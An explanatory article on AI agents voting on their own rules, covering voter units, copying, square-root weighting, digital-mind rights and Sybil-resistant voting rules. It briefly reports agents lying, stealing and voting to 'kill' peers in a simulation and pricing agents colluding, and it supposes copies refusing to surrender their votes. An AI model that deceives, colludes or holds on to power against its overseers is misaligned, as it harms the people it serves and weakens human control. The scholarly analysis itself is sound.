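# Voting and Collective Rule-Making by Populations of AI Agents

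## What does it mean for AI agents to vote on their own rules?

An AI agent is a program, now usually driven by a language model, that carries out tasks over many steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and makes some decisions without asking a person. Agents increasingly work in groups, and a group needs rules about who may spend money, who may delete a file and whose work must be reviewed. People normally write those rules. In collective rule-making, agents hold part of that power and use it to propose rules and vote on them. The subject draws on constitutional theory, on experiments in which language models make rules, most of them from 2025 and 2026, and on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many individual preferences or judgements into one decision.

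Suppose ten agents, each working for a different department of one company, share a computing budget of $1,000 a day. The only rule is that any agent may spend whatever is left, and the money is usually gone by noon. One agent proposes a limit of $100 per agent per day. Another replies that some departments need nothing on most days, and amends the proposal so that the limit ends at 6 p.m. and any agent may then spend what remains. Nine agents vote, and the amended proposal passes seven to two. The payment software loads the new rule and rejects the next order that breaks it.

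An agent's principal is the department it acts for. Each agent runs on a base model, the trained model that supplies its abilities, and all ten may run on the same one. An instance is one running agent. An agent consists of a model, written instructions and a stored memory, so its operator can copy it within minutes. A copy that then develops separately from the original is a fork. Human voters cannot be copied this way, and this difference causes much of the difficulty of agent voting.

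The constitution of such a group is the set of written rules that bind it, including the rules for making rules. The spending limit is an ordinary rule, while "a proposal passes if more than half of the votes cast favour it" is a rule for making rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for agents that manage buildings, offers a stricter definition, in which a constitution must bind every agent in the group regardless of who built it, govern how lower rules are added and removed, be harder to change than those rules, and have enforcement machinery separate from the agents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the word differently, for a text that guides a model's training.

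### From proposal to enforcement

A rule starts as a proposal. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), an experiment on how agents might design their own constitution, each agent sees the current rules and statistics on how its simulated society has fared. It may then propose a limited number of changes, each adding, modifying or repealing a rule, and must explain why each would help. An amendment can change a draft before the vote, as the second agent did with the spending limit, or a rule already in force.

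Ratification is the vote that turns a proposal into a binding rule. It may require a majority, which is more than half of the votes cast, or a supermajority, which is a set share above one half, such as 70%. If nine of a group's ten members vote and seven are in favor, the proposal meets both requirements, whether the 70% is measured against votes cast (78%) or all members (exactly 70%). If one of those supporters had not voted, the proposal would have had 75% of the votes cast but only 60% of all members, so it would have met the 70% requirement under the first measure and not the second.

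A quorum is the smallest turnout at which a vote counts. It prevents two or three agents from making rules while the rest are busy, but it can also reward opponents for not voting. With a quorum of eight, the spending limit passes if its two opponents vote against it, but fails if they stay away, because turnout falls to seven. The Arbitrum DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation whose members govern a blockchain network by voting with tokens, has used a formula that removes this incentive to stay away. According to Goverland, an app that tracks such votes, one 2025 ballot required "for" to be the majority preference, and required votes for and abstentions together to reach 3% of the votable tokens. Votes against did not count towards the quorum.

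The status quo is the set of rules that stays in force if no proposal passes. It favours whoever already does well under it, so an agent that always reaches the money before the others only needs to block proposals to keep its advantage. The status quo can also be hard to change in practice. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents saw a dry run of each proposed law before they voted. In the baseline condition of one game, they ratified 226 of 852 valid proposals, about a quarter.

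The vote has an effect because its result is enforced. In the budget example, the payment software, not the agents, controls the account, so an agent that loses the vote cannot ignore the result. If the agents could edit that software, the limit would last only as long as they all chose to leave the code alone.

### Votes about facts and votes about interests

Some votes are meant to establish a fact. If nine agents review a piece of code and vote on whether it is safe to release, they are trying to learn whether it contains a dangerous flaw. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 why voting can work for such questions. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly. It also assumes that voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make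 another's more likely. Under those conditions, the majority of an odd number of voters (three or more) is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

If nine independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are. The chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴, or 25.1%, where 126 is the number of ways to pick five voters from nine. The chance is also 25.1% for exactly six, 16.1% for seven, 6.0% for eight and 1.0% for nine, and the 73% is the sum of these. With three such voters the majority would be right 65% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

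Other votes settle a conflict. When several departments each want the last $200 of the day's budget, there is no correct answer to discover, and the vote is a way of choosing that all of them can accept. Which sort of vote agents face depends partly on how they relate to one another. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a coding team with a market. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together have separate jobs but no interests apart from the software, so their disagreements are about what will work. Agents in a market each pursue a profit, for themselves or for a user, and may do so at one another's expense. Lee and colleagues note that a shared objective does not remove the conflict, because every trader may have the same aim of maximising its own profit. Ten copies of one agent would still be opposed if each were told to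 secure as much of the budget as it could for its own department.

Duplicate voters therefore do a different kind of damage in each setting. If eight of the nine code reviewers are copies of the ninth and always agree with it, the nine ballots carry only as much information as one, and the majority is right 60% of the time instead of 73%. The unanimous tally also makes the group more confident, even though it is right less often. Agents that share a base model fall somewhere between independent voters and exact copies, depending on how often they err together.

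Copies can distort the budget vote even when none of them is mistaken. A department that starts nine copies of its agent controls ten of the 19 votes, enough to vote itself the whole $1,000, and every copy reports the department's wish accurately. A group that wants the truth needs voters who make different mistakes, and it may gain by giving extra weight to a voter that is right more often. A group that divides money needs to stop a principal from gaining extra votes by copying its agent. Unanimity is not a warning sign in that case, because if eight departments really want the limit, a fair count should show eight matching ballots.

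The best voting rule can depend on the same distinction. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, discusses quadratic voting, in which the price of a voter's votes on an issue rises with the square of the number bought. It cites theoretical work proving that the rule is efficient for adding up preferences. It also cites work finding that when everyone would gain from a good proposal but some voters know more than others about its quality, quadratic voting can lead the better informed to abstain and can do worse than ordinary linear voting.

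Most real proposals mix questions of fact with questions of interest. To vote on a spending limit, agents have to predict whether it would make the money last until evening and decide who should go short if it doesn't. An agent whose department would lose under the limit has a reason to argue that it won't work, which makes that agent's forecast less useful to the others.

### Voting for oneself and voting for a person

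The ten agents in the example are proxies, meaning that they vote on behalf of a principal. A proxy's ballot can be checked by asking the department what it would have chosen, but there is no such outside standard for an agent that votes for itself. Its interest is whatever aim its instructions, training or memory supply, such as staying in the game in a simulation where members can remove one another. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes Emergence World 2, a 16-day simulation by the start-up Emergence in which agents voted to "kill" one of the group.

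The case for proxies rests on turnout. Event Horizon, an organisation that has run AI voters in the Arbitrum DAO, argues that 1,000 agents that represent 1,000 people with 95% accuracy are clearly better than ten people who represent themselves perfectly. That holds if the errors are random. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 people oppose a proposal and 480 favour it. Fifty random errors would rarely change the result, but if all fifty were opponents recorded as supporters, the proposal would pass by 530 to 470. Agents built on the same base model could plausibly err in the same direction, so the accuracy figure alone does not show that proxies are better.

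### Why the question has become practical

AI agents now deal with one another on behalf of people who never see the exchange. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) explains the difficulty using Thomas Hobbes's idea that a representative who makes an agreement with authority binds the person who authorised him. A person who authorises an agent to buy or negotiate is bound in the same way. But when thousands of agents bargain, they settle on going prices and standard terms that none of the people they represent approved, and these limit what every later agent can obtain. Baronchelli cites experiments in which pricing algorithms, and later agents built on language models, learned to charge more than a competitive market would allow without agreeing to do so. He proposes dividing powers among several institutions, as markets do, and agents' votes are at most one part of such a scheme.

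Agents can also end up with a ruler when nobody gives them a procedure for choosing one. In November 2026 Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* described an experiment that put 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, into the video game Minecraft and told them to build a prosperous civilisation. Ada's name came first in the directory, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent it their first direct message. Without any discussion or vote, Ada drew up the settlement plan, and others began asking it for permission before they acted. Ada seems to have become ruler largely because its name came first alphabetically.

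AI agents have already cast votes that counted outside simulations. In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO lent 7,000,000 of its voting tokens for one year to a pool run by Event Horizon, which was meant to give more say to people who owned few tokens. The loan made the pool the 19th-largest voter, according to L2BEAT, an analytics group that also votes in the DAO. By May 2025 Event Horizon had moved all the pool's voting to AI agents. Each person described their wishes to an agent in a chat, and the agent voted accordingly. The person could also tell it how to vote on a particular proposal. Event Horizon counted more than 120 agents within the first couple of weeks and said it aimed for each to represent a real person or organisation. It could freeze agents it found suspicious.

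L2BEAT objected that the DAO had approved a scheme for human voters and had never ratified this one. Sinkas, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, gave members three options: leave the pool's power alone, cut it to 100,000 tokens, or revoke it. In the pool's own ballot, 189 votes went to the cut, 25 to no change and three to revocation, with one abstention. The DAO also chose the cut, and 6,900,000 tokens began returning to the treasury, according to an update in the same forum thread. The pool's ballot is weak evidence that agents will give up power voluntarily, since they were voting as proxies and Event Horizon's founder openly supported the proposal. One delegate also asked who controlled the 187 active agents, when barely 18 individuals had voted the previous December.

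Goverland lists another of the pool's ballots, 199 to 20 in favour of a 4.5% quorum for the DAO's constitutional proposals, which is a rule about how rules are made. The tally does not separate votes where an agent judged for itself what its principal wanted from votes where the principal instructed it directly. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a practitioner's review, reports that the delegation expired around September 2025 and the DAO did not renew it.

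There is much less evidence of a population of agents making its own rules with real consequences. Xia and colleagues reviewed five research systems for AI in DAO governance, and none had been used in a working DAO with real stakes. One of them, *DAO-AI* (2025), tested its AI voter on 3,383 past proposals without casting a live ballot. ClawDAO describes itself as a community in which AI agents make all the rules and no human administers anything, but that description does not establish how many agents joined or whether they passed any rule.

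It may be impossible to count all the AI agents that vote in DAOs. Realms, a platform for running DAOs, publishes instructions for delegating voting power to an address that an AI agent controls, and no one can tell from an address alone whether a person or a program controls it. Xia and colleagues conclude that a DAO cannot cap the voting power of AI agents until it can reliably tell agents from people and detect when one participant is using several identities. They also conclude that no current standard guarantees this.

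## Who should hold a vote: each copy, each model or each owner?

Before agents can vote, someone has to decide what counts as one voter. Suppose three owners share a pool of computing time. Ana runs one agent, Ben runs nine and a firm runs 90, and every agent votes as its owner wants. If each agent has one vote, the firm holds 90% of the votes and can pass any rule, even one that needs a 70% supermajority. If each owner has one vote, Ana and Ben together can outvote the firm.

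Other units depend on more than the number of agents. Suppose that Ana and Ben run all their agents on base model A, and that Ben built one agent and copied it eight times. The firm built two agents and runs 60 copies of one on model A and 30 copies of the other on model B. Ana and Ben have each paid the group a $1,000 deposit, and the firm has paid $8,000. In the past three months the group accepted 20 pieces of work from Ana's agent, 60 from Ben's agents and 120 from the firm's.

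| Unit | Ana | Ben | Firm | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 1% | 9% | 90% | Starting more copies |
| One vote per base model, cast by the majority of its agents | 0% | 0% | 100% | Outnumbering others on a model, or registering new models |
| One vote per principal | 33% | 33% | 33% | Registering under several names |
| Votes in proportion to deposit | 10% | 10% | 80% | Depositing more |
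| Votes in proportion to accepted work | 10% | 30% | 60% | Producing whatever the group counts as work |
| Square root of the number of agents | 7% | 22% | 70% | Starting copies, and registering them under several names |
| One vote per original agent, divided among its copies | 25% | 25% | 50% | Passing off copies as new agents |

Giving each copy a vote is the simplest method, because the group needs to know only which agents are running. It also gives a say to every agent that does part of the work. But it lets owners gain votes by making more copies. For example, a department could vote itself the whole budget by starting enough copies of its agent.

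Giving each base model one vote makes some sense when agents vote about facts, since agents on the same model tend to repeat one another's mistakes, but it makes little sense when they divide a budget. Ana's and Ben's ten agents would share model A's vote with 60 of the firm's agents, which would outvote them. The firm would also control model B's vote, since it is that model's only user. An owner could also get another vote by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further on new data) and registering the result as a new one.

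The argument for giving each owner one vote is that Ben's nine agents let him do more work but have no wishes apart from his. The weakness is that one owner can pose as several. If the firm registers nine subsidiaries as additional owners, it holds ten of the 12 votes, or 83%, so the rule works only as well as the group's defences against false identities. The rule also gives a firm with 5,000 employees the same single vote as Ana.

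If votes are proportional to a deposit, an owner gains nothing by copying an agent, because $8,000 carries the same weight whether it backs one agent or 90. Large depositors also lose the most if a bad rule ruins the group, so they have a reason to vote carefully. But wealthier owners then have more power, as they did in early democracies. *Reimagining Democracy* (2025) points out that those democracies limited participation by land ownership, as well as by gender and race. Weighting votes by computing power favors the wealthy in much the same way, since computing power costs money.

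When agents earn votes through accepted work, those who do the most for the group have the most say. Newcomers start with no votes, and established members can keep them weak by voting on what counts as work. A copy of an agent remembers doing the original's work, so the group has to credit each piece of work once, not once for every agent that remembers it.

Dividing one vote among an agent's copies removes the gain from copying without requiring anyone to know who owns them. Ben's nine agents each get a ninth of a vote. The firm still gets two votes because it built two agents. Any owner could gain an extra vote by building a nearly identical agent from scratch and denying that it was a copy.

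### The square-root rule

Square-root weighting looks like a fair compromise between counting owners and counting agents. Ana gets a weight of 1, Ben gets 3 and the firm gets about 9.5, out of a total of 13.5. The best-known argument for such weights comes from the British scientist Lionel Penrose and concerns councils in which each representative casts a single block of votes for a population. Kirsch's example in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* is the Council of the European Union. Under the rules he describes, Malta had three votes for about 400,000 people and Germany had 29 for more than 82 million.

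Penrose's rule aims to give every citizen the same influence on the council. A citizen has influence only when her vote tips the majority in her own country. Suppose that nine people vote yes or no independently, each with an even chance. One of them tips the result when the other eight split four to four, which happens 27% of the time. In a group of 99, the other 98 split evenly about 8% of the time. The group is 11 times as large, but each member's chance of tipping the result is only about 3.4 times smaller, close to the square root of 11. The rule therefore gives the larger group's representative about 3.3 times as much power as the smaller group's, and gives Germany about 14 times as much as Malta.

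The argument depends on voters deciding independently. Kirsch shows why with a different definition of fairness, under which the council's result should match the popular vote as closely as possible. The best weight for a group is then proportional to its expected margin, the average gap between its majority and its minority. Ninety independent voters have an expected margin of about 7.5 votes, roughly a 49 to 41 split, because most of their opinions cancel out. With independent voters, the margin grows with the square root of the group's size, which gives Penrose's rule again.

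Copies with the same instructions vote alike, so their opinions don't cancel out. Ninety copies vote 90 to 0, a margin of 90, so the best weight for the group is proportional to the number of copies. Voting alike also changes each member's influence. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) notes that when a whole population votes alike, one citizen's voting power is inversely proportional to the population's size.

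Partial agreement is enough to break the square root rule. Suppose every proposal pushes all of the firm's agents the same way, so that each has a 60% chance of voting with the push. The expected margin is then about 18 for 90 agents and about 180 for 900. If the agents voted independently, it would rise only from about 7.5 to about 24. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) shows that any shared bias of this kind makes the best weight proportional to population, and that the square root is the exception for independent voters. Kirsch finds, however, that the rule survives if voters influence one another only weakly, and that a bias that fades as the group grows can give weights between the square root and full proportionality. There is little reason to expect the bias to fade among agents on one base model as their owner adds more of them.

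Taken literally, this theory would give the firm a weight of 90 if each copy counts as someone whose opinion matters. If the copies only repeat the firm's wish, there is one opinion to represent, and the firm should have one vote. Neither reading gives a weight of 9.5, the square root of 90. The square root would fit if the firm's 90 agents served 90 customers who decided separately, and the firm cast one block vote for all of them.

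A group may still want the square root as a compromise, but it would need another argument for it and would have to know who owns which agents. If the firm registers each of its 90 agents under a different owner, each agent has a weight of 1, and the firm's share rises from 70% to 96%. That is more than it would hold under one vote per instance, because Ben's nine agents still have a combined weight of only 3.

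### When agents have interests of their own

Ana's, Ben's and the firm's agents are tools, and copying a tool adds nobody whose interests count. Some philosophers consider AI systems whose interests would matter for their own sake. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft* (2026), imagines an AI person named Shriya who duplicates herself. If Shriya deserves rights, her duplicate seems to deserve them too, and a duplicate without a vote would not be Shriya's equal. An owner could not properly vote on behalf of such agents, because their interests might conflict with the owner's, for instance over whether they may refuse work. Giving each copy a vote then seems right, but it would let whoever can afford the most copies win.

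In *Robot rights rule* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo asked which right people should take away from a sentient machine that claims both the right to copy itself and the right to take part in democracy. In The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), he imagined an AI that makes 10 million versions of itself every second and asked whether all of them should vote.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) present a tentative argument in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Digital minds with human-like capacities would therefore have a strong claim to equal treatment, including an equal vote. But software is quick and cheap to copy, and its maker can choose to copy a mind that reliably supports a particular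 cause. Under one person, one vote, a side could then win an election by paying for more copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

They also argue that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. Copies that someone mass-produced illegally might be given less political power than similar minds with a different origin, which would reduce both the incentive to make them and the harm they could do. But this would restrict the copies because of an offence their maker committed.

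In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, they argue, societies would probably limit how fast anyone could reproduce. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making creators share their own vote with their copies. If these rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

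One reply is that democracies already have a milder form of this problem, because parents can have many children and teach them their politics. *Ideas wanted*, an older discussion on the forum Less Wrong, makes this comparison while considering democracy among "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's term for human minds that run as software. However, children wait 18 years to vote and are expensive to raise, so hardly anyone has them in order to win an election. Copies could also be made to wait before voting. Schwitzgebel thinks 18 years is too long for a mind that is already mature, and fears that even seven years, a typical wait for citizenship, could lead to political chaos after a few elections. A copy could also spend the wait switched off, which would cost almost nothing, so the rule would have to count only the time it had been running.

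Regulating creation also has problems. Schwitzgebel calculates that if every AI person could duplicate itself only once a year, the population could still double annually, a thousandfold increase in ten years. One participant in *Ideas wanted* argued that if every legal copy had a vote, the state would have to restrict legal copying severely, which would probably lead to either a large majority of unlicensed copies without rights or a hidden population that the state hunted down. Another suggested punishing the maker of an illegal copy instead, by transferring the maker's rights to the copy. Someone objected that a person about to duplicate herself has no reason to care which of the two keeps the rights, since both will remember being her.

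Differences in speed also make it uncertain whether each instance should have one vote. *Ideas wanted* asks whether a mind running at ten times normal speed should have ten votes, since a four-year term of government would feel like 40 years to it. One answer in the discussion was that such a rule gives the rich more power if money buys speed. Schwitzgebel asks whether a mind that runs at a tenth of normal speed, and so has a tenth of the thoughts and joys in a year, should have a tenth of a vote.

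### When does a fork become a separate voter?

Suppose Ben copies one of his agents and hands the copy to Cleo, who gives it new instructions. After a few months, the two agents have different memories and habits. If agents are tools, these differences don't matter for voting, but the change of owner does. Ben should keep his vote, and Cleo should have one if she belongs to the group. If Ben had kept the copy, it would not have added to his vote, however different it became. If agents have interests of their own, the copy may have become a voter itself, and the group needs a rule for deciding when that happens.

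A fixed electoral roll lists the voters as of a certain date, so copies made later get no vote. Nobody gains votes by copying, and nobody has to judge whether two agents are different enough. But the fork never gets a vote, however long it runs, and neither does Cleo if she arrived after the roll closed. The group could reopen the roll, but the existing voters would decide whom to add, and every addition would weaken their own votes. In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), a volume of working papers, the philosopher Robert Goodin recalls that middle-class people in nineteenth-century Britain, once they had the vote, were in no hurry to extend it to others.

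Under a rule of inheritance, the original's vote splits when it makes a copy. Ben's agent and its fork have half a vote each, and if the fork copies itself, it and the new copy have a quarter each. As a participant in *Ideas wanted* pointed out, the total never changes. Copies start with the original's opinions, so the balance of votes shifts only when someone changes their mind. Nobody can gain by making copies just before an election and merging with them afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for treating copies as a unit. They suggest that closely related instances might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person today remains responsible for what she did years ago. But the rule becomes more unfair with time, because after 20 years of separate life the fork still has half a vote, while an agent that never copied itself has a whole one.

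A test of divergence would give the fork a full vote once it differed enough from the original. This fits the intuition that a duplicate made this morning is hardly a second voter, while one with years of separate experience may be. But divergence is hard to measure. Suppose the group asks both agents how they would vote on 100 past proposals and requires them to differ on at least 20. Ben could instruct the fork to disagree on 20 trivial ones and then vote with the original whenever money was at stake. *Ideas wanted* contains the same objection, that a required percentage of divergence would be too easy to hack. One participant added that a government that prescribed how copies must differ from their originals, so that they would vote differently, might as well set the policy itself.

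Such a test also penalises forks that reach the same view independently. Two forks might work apart for 20 years and still both favour a spending limit, each for its own reasons. Schwitzgebel discusses a similar pair when asking whether losing a duplicate is as bad as an ordinary death. He suggests that a separate life, with its own relationships, might matter even if the two remain almost identical. A group that accepted this would allot votes by how long the forks had lived separately, regardless of how alike they still were.

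Inheritance seems the best default of these rules. It needs only an accurate record of who copied whom, and if the group gets a case wrong, the fork has too little influence but nobody gains control by making copies. A group could soften the rule by letting each copy's share grow back to a full vote over several years, but an owner who planned far enough ahead could then build up a majority by copying.

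### Who belongs to the electorate at all?

Every rule in the table gives votes to agents or their owners, so Dora, who runs no agents, has no vote. But she buys computing time from the same supplier, and her price rises whenever the group uses more. Political theorists call the question of who may take part in a decision the boundary problem, and they have two main answers. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, which would give Dora a say. The all-subjected principle would leave her out, because it includes only those whom the decision binds and the spending rules don't apply to her.

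In the volume that Bowman edited, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask whether either principle could ever include an AI system. Having affected interests is a very loose requirement. An AI system that pursues goals has interests in a thin sense, because events can help or hinder those goals, but so does a virus. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that the affected-interests principle needs a further condition, which they call patiency, such as the capacity for consciousness or feeling.

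The all-subjected principle requires agency, and how much depends on what it means to be subject to a law. On the most formal reading, a voter only has to be a legal person. Legislators can grant that status to almost anything, and India and New Zealand have granted it to rivers. A stricter reading requires that the voter can understand the rules and follow them. The strictest also requires that it can accept the rules as legitimate, not just adapt to them. The agents with the $100 spending limit might fail even the second requirement, because software rejects every order over the limit and they can't choose whether to comply. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg expect that AI could learn to comply with law, but think it far less clear that any AI will meet all the conditions.

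Agents that only deliver their owners' ballots don't need to meet these conditions, because the voters are the owners. The conditions matter when an agent would vote on its own behalf, and we may not know for a long time whether it meets them. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Full Rights Dilemma* that AI systems whose personhood is debatable may arrive soon, and that either response to them is risky. Treating them as persons could sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests, while refusing could gravely wrong beings that deserve better. In voting, wrongly withholding votes is easier to correct than wrongly granting them, because a group can grant votes later but would need the agents' consent to take back a vote given to each instance, which the firm's 90 agents could refuse.

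## How can a vote withstand someone who creates more agents?

Any rule about who holds a vote has to withstand owners who try to get around it. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many to gain influence. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), a study of trading systems, counts an identity as a Sybil if its principal controls at least one other identity, so all nine of Ben's agents are Sybils. For a vote, it is more useful to count only the extra identities, which gives Ben one real vote and eight fakes. If each owner deserves one vote, the 100 agents of Ana, Ben and the firm represent three real votes and 97 fakes.

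Someone who votes under a false identity in a human election needs a forged document or an accomplice and risks prison, while the owner of an agent can create more voters with a few lines of code. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a system in which agents jointly maintain a knowledge base, and notes that an attacker can start thousands of agents by program at almost no cost. Punishment also works badly. A ban has little social consequence for an agent, and its owner can register another. Many agents keep no memory from one session to the next, so a warning may have no effect on what they do later.

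Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone on the internet and counted about 17,000 human owners in it, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and people could post while posing as agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) adds that one human account could control hundreds of agents at once, and that the site had no way to detect this.

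Neither number is a reliable headcount. One person may hold several owner accounts, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a human as optional. Many agents also seem to have been idle. The site's homepage once showed more than 2.8 million agents, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 distinct agents in data from the first 61 days. Idle accounts still matter because their owners can activate them on the day of a vote. If Moltbook had held a referendum with one vote per agent, an attacker could have matched all 1.5 million existing agents by leaving the loop running.

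### When nobody can check identities

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies which voting rules remain safe when a group can't tell whether two votes come from the same participant. It requires that nobody gain by voting more than once or by not voting, and that the rule treat all alternatives alike. Only very weak rules meet these conditions. With some fixed probability, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an alternative at random. Otherwise it draws two alternatives at random and picks the one that all votes favor, or flips a coin if the votes are not unanimous.

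The reason is easiest to see with two alternatives, A and B. Once A has one vote, a second vote for A must not raise its chance of winning, or somebody would gain by voting twice. It must not lower that chance either, or an honest second supporter would do better not to vote. So 100 votes for A have the same effect as one, and the same holds for B. A tally of 100 to 1 must therefore give A the same chance of winning as a tally of 1 to 1, which is one half if the rule treats A and B alike.

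A group that votes on rules can favor the status quo by adopting a proposal only if nobody opposes it. Extra supporters would then have no effect, nor would any objection after the first, so nobody would have a reason to create more agents. But any single participant could block every change.

### Making extra votes expensive

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) instead gives each voter one free vote and charges for each further one. The price, c, is a share of what winning is worth to the voter. Under the paper's best rule for two alternatives, a unanimous choice always wins. Otherwise, the leading side's probability of winning is one half plus c for each vote of its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If c is 0.15, a lead of three votes wins 95% of the time and a lead of four always wins. An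 extra vote then adds at most 15 percentage points to a voter's chance of winning and costs as much as those 15 points are worth, so the voter gains nothing by buying it.

The rule uses chance only when the vote is close, which happens less often as the electorate grows, so the probability that the majority wins approaches 1. But an extra agent may cost far too little for this to work well. If winning is worth $1,000 and registering another agent costs a cent, c is 0.00001, and a side needs a lead of 50,000 votes to be sure of winning. At $10 per agent, it needs a lead of 50. Ordinary majority rule is safe only when an extra vote costs at least half of what winning is worth, which is $500 here. The group must also be able to tell which of an owner's votes is the free one, or it will have to charge honest voters too.

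Voters on the same side can also share the cost. With c at 0.15 and a two-to-two tie, the two supporters of A can each buy one more vote, which raises their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points for a price of 15 each. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such pacts, but it is much weaker. Under it, a side leading five to two wins only 66% of the time instead of 95%. With c at 0.1 and an electorate in which each voter favours A with a probability between one third and two thirds, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows. Agents that can message and pay one another could easily make such pacts.

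Quadratic voting fails when one owner can create many identities, because it charges each identity the square of the number of votes it buys. Ten votes cost $100 if one identity buys them all, but only $10 if ten identities buy one each. A registration fee doesn't solve this. If each identity costs a fee f and an owner spreads v votes evenly over k identities, the total cost is kf + v²/k. The cheapest choice is k = v/√f, which gives a total of 2v√f. With a $1 fee, each vote then costs $2 however many the owner buys, so the price per vote no longer rises.

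Weighting votes by money avoids the problem, as the last section explained for deposits. Lenzi (2024) calls this coin voting when the money is blockchain tokens, and points out in *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism* that it ignores how strongly each holder cares about the issue. He proposes a scheme in which voters make a deposit on each alternative and get some or all of it back, depending on the result. Under this scheme, each additional participant lowers everyone's expected gain from voting, so someone who poses as several voters loses more than they gain.

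Lenzi's proof assumes that voters are indifferent to risk, that they form no coalitions and that their beliefs about one another take a particular form. The penalty for splitting also falls on honest voters in a large group. In his formula, each additional participant divides the expected gain from voting by 1.5. With 20 participants, the gain is about 1,500 times smaller than with two, other things being equal, so an owner would have little reason to vote.

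### Requiring more votes for a change

Another defence accepts that some voters are fake and makes it harder to change the rules. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that the status quo should be an option in every vote, because whoever draws up the list of proposals could otherwise abolish it by leaving it out. They and Gal Shahaf used the status quo as a safeguard against fake voters. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) restate and extend this work in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*.

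The defence should stop fake voters from forcing through a change that most real voters don't want, while still letting real voters make a change they all agree on, even if every fake votes against it. Suppose everyone votes and 20 of the 100 votes are fake. All 20 fakes may support a proposal, so it needs at least 61 votes to ensure that at least 41 of the 80 real voters, a majority, want it.

If a share s of the votes is fake, real voters cast the remaining 1 − s. Half of the real votes plus all the fake ones make up (1 − s)/2 + s, or 1/2 + s/2, of the total. A change should need more than this share of all votes, so that it can't pass without a majority of the real voters. If every fake vote opposes a change, the real voters have to reach the threshold alone, which is possible only if 1 − s is greater than 1/2 + s/2, meaning s is below one third.

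| Fakes among 100 votes | Votes needed for a change | Real voters | Share of real voters needed if all fakes oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 100 | 51% |
| 10 | 56 | 90 | 62% |
| 20 | 61 | 80 | 76% |
| 30 | 66 | 70 | 94% |
| 33 | 67 | 67 | 100% |
| 34 | 68 | 66 | Impossible |

Meir and colleagues prove that no other voting rule can exceed this limit. Suppose there are 34 fake voters and 66 real ones, and the tally is 66 to 34 in favor of a proposal. If all the real voters support it and all the fakes oppose it, it should pass. If the 34 fakes and 32 real voters support it and the other 34 real voters oppose it, it should fail. The tally is the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the votes can get both right.

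If a supermajority rule requires at least 70 of 100 votes, no change can pass without the support of most real voters as long as fewer than 40 votes are fake. But an attacker with more than 30 fake votes can block every change, even one that all the real voters want. This is enough for an attacker who benefits from the current rules, and it harms the group when a rule needs to change quickly, for instance because a shared budget is running out.

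The defence also depends on an estimate of s. If the group assumes 20 fakes and requires 61 votes when there are really 35, the fakes need only 26 of the 65 real voters to pass any proposal. A limit of one third means fewer than half as many fakes as real voters. If each of Moltbook's 17,000 owners deserved one vote, about 99% of its agents would be surplus. Even if the site had started again with one agent per owner, a single person could have broken the limit by registering 8,500 more.

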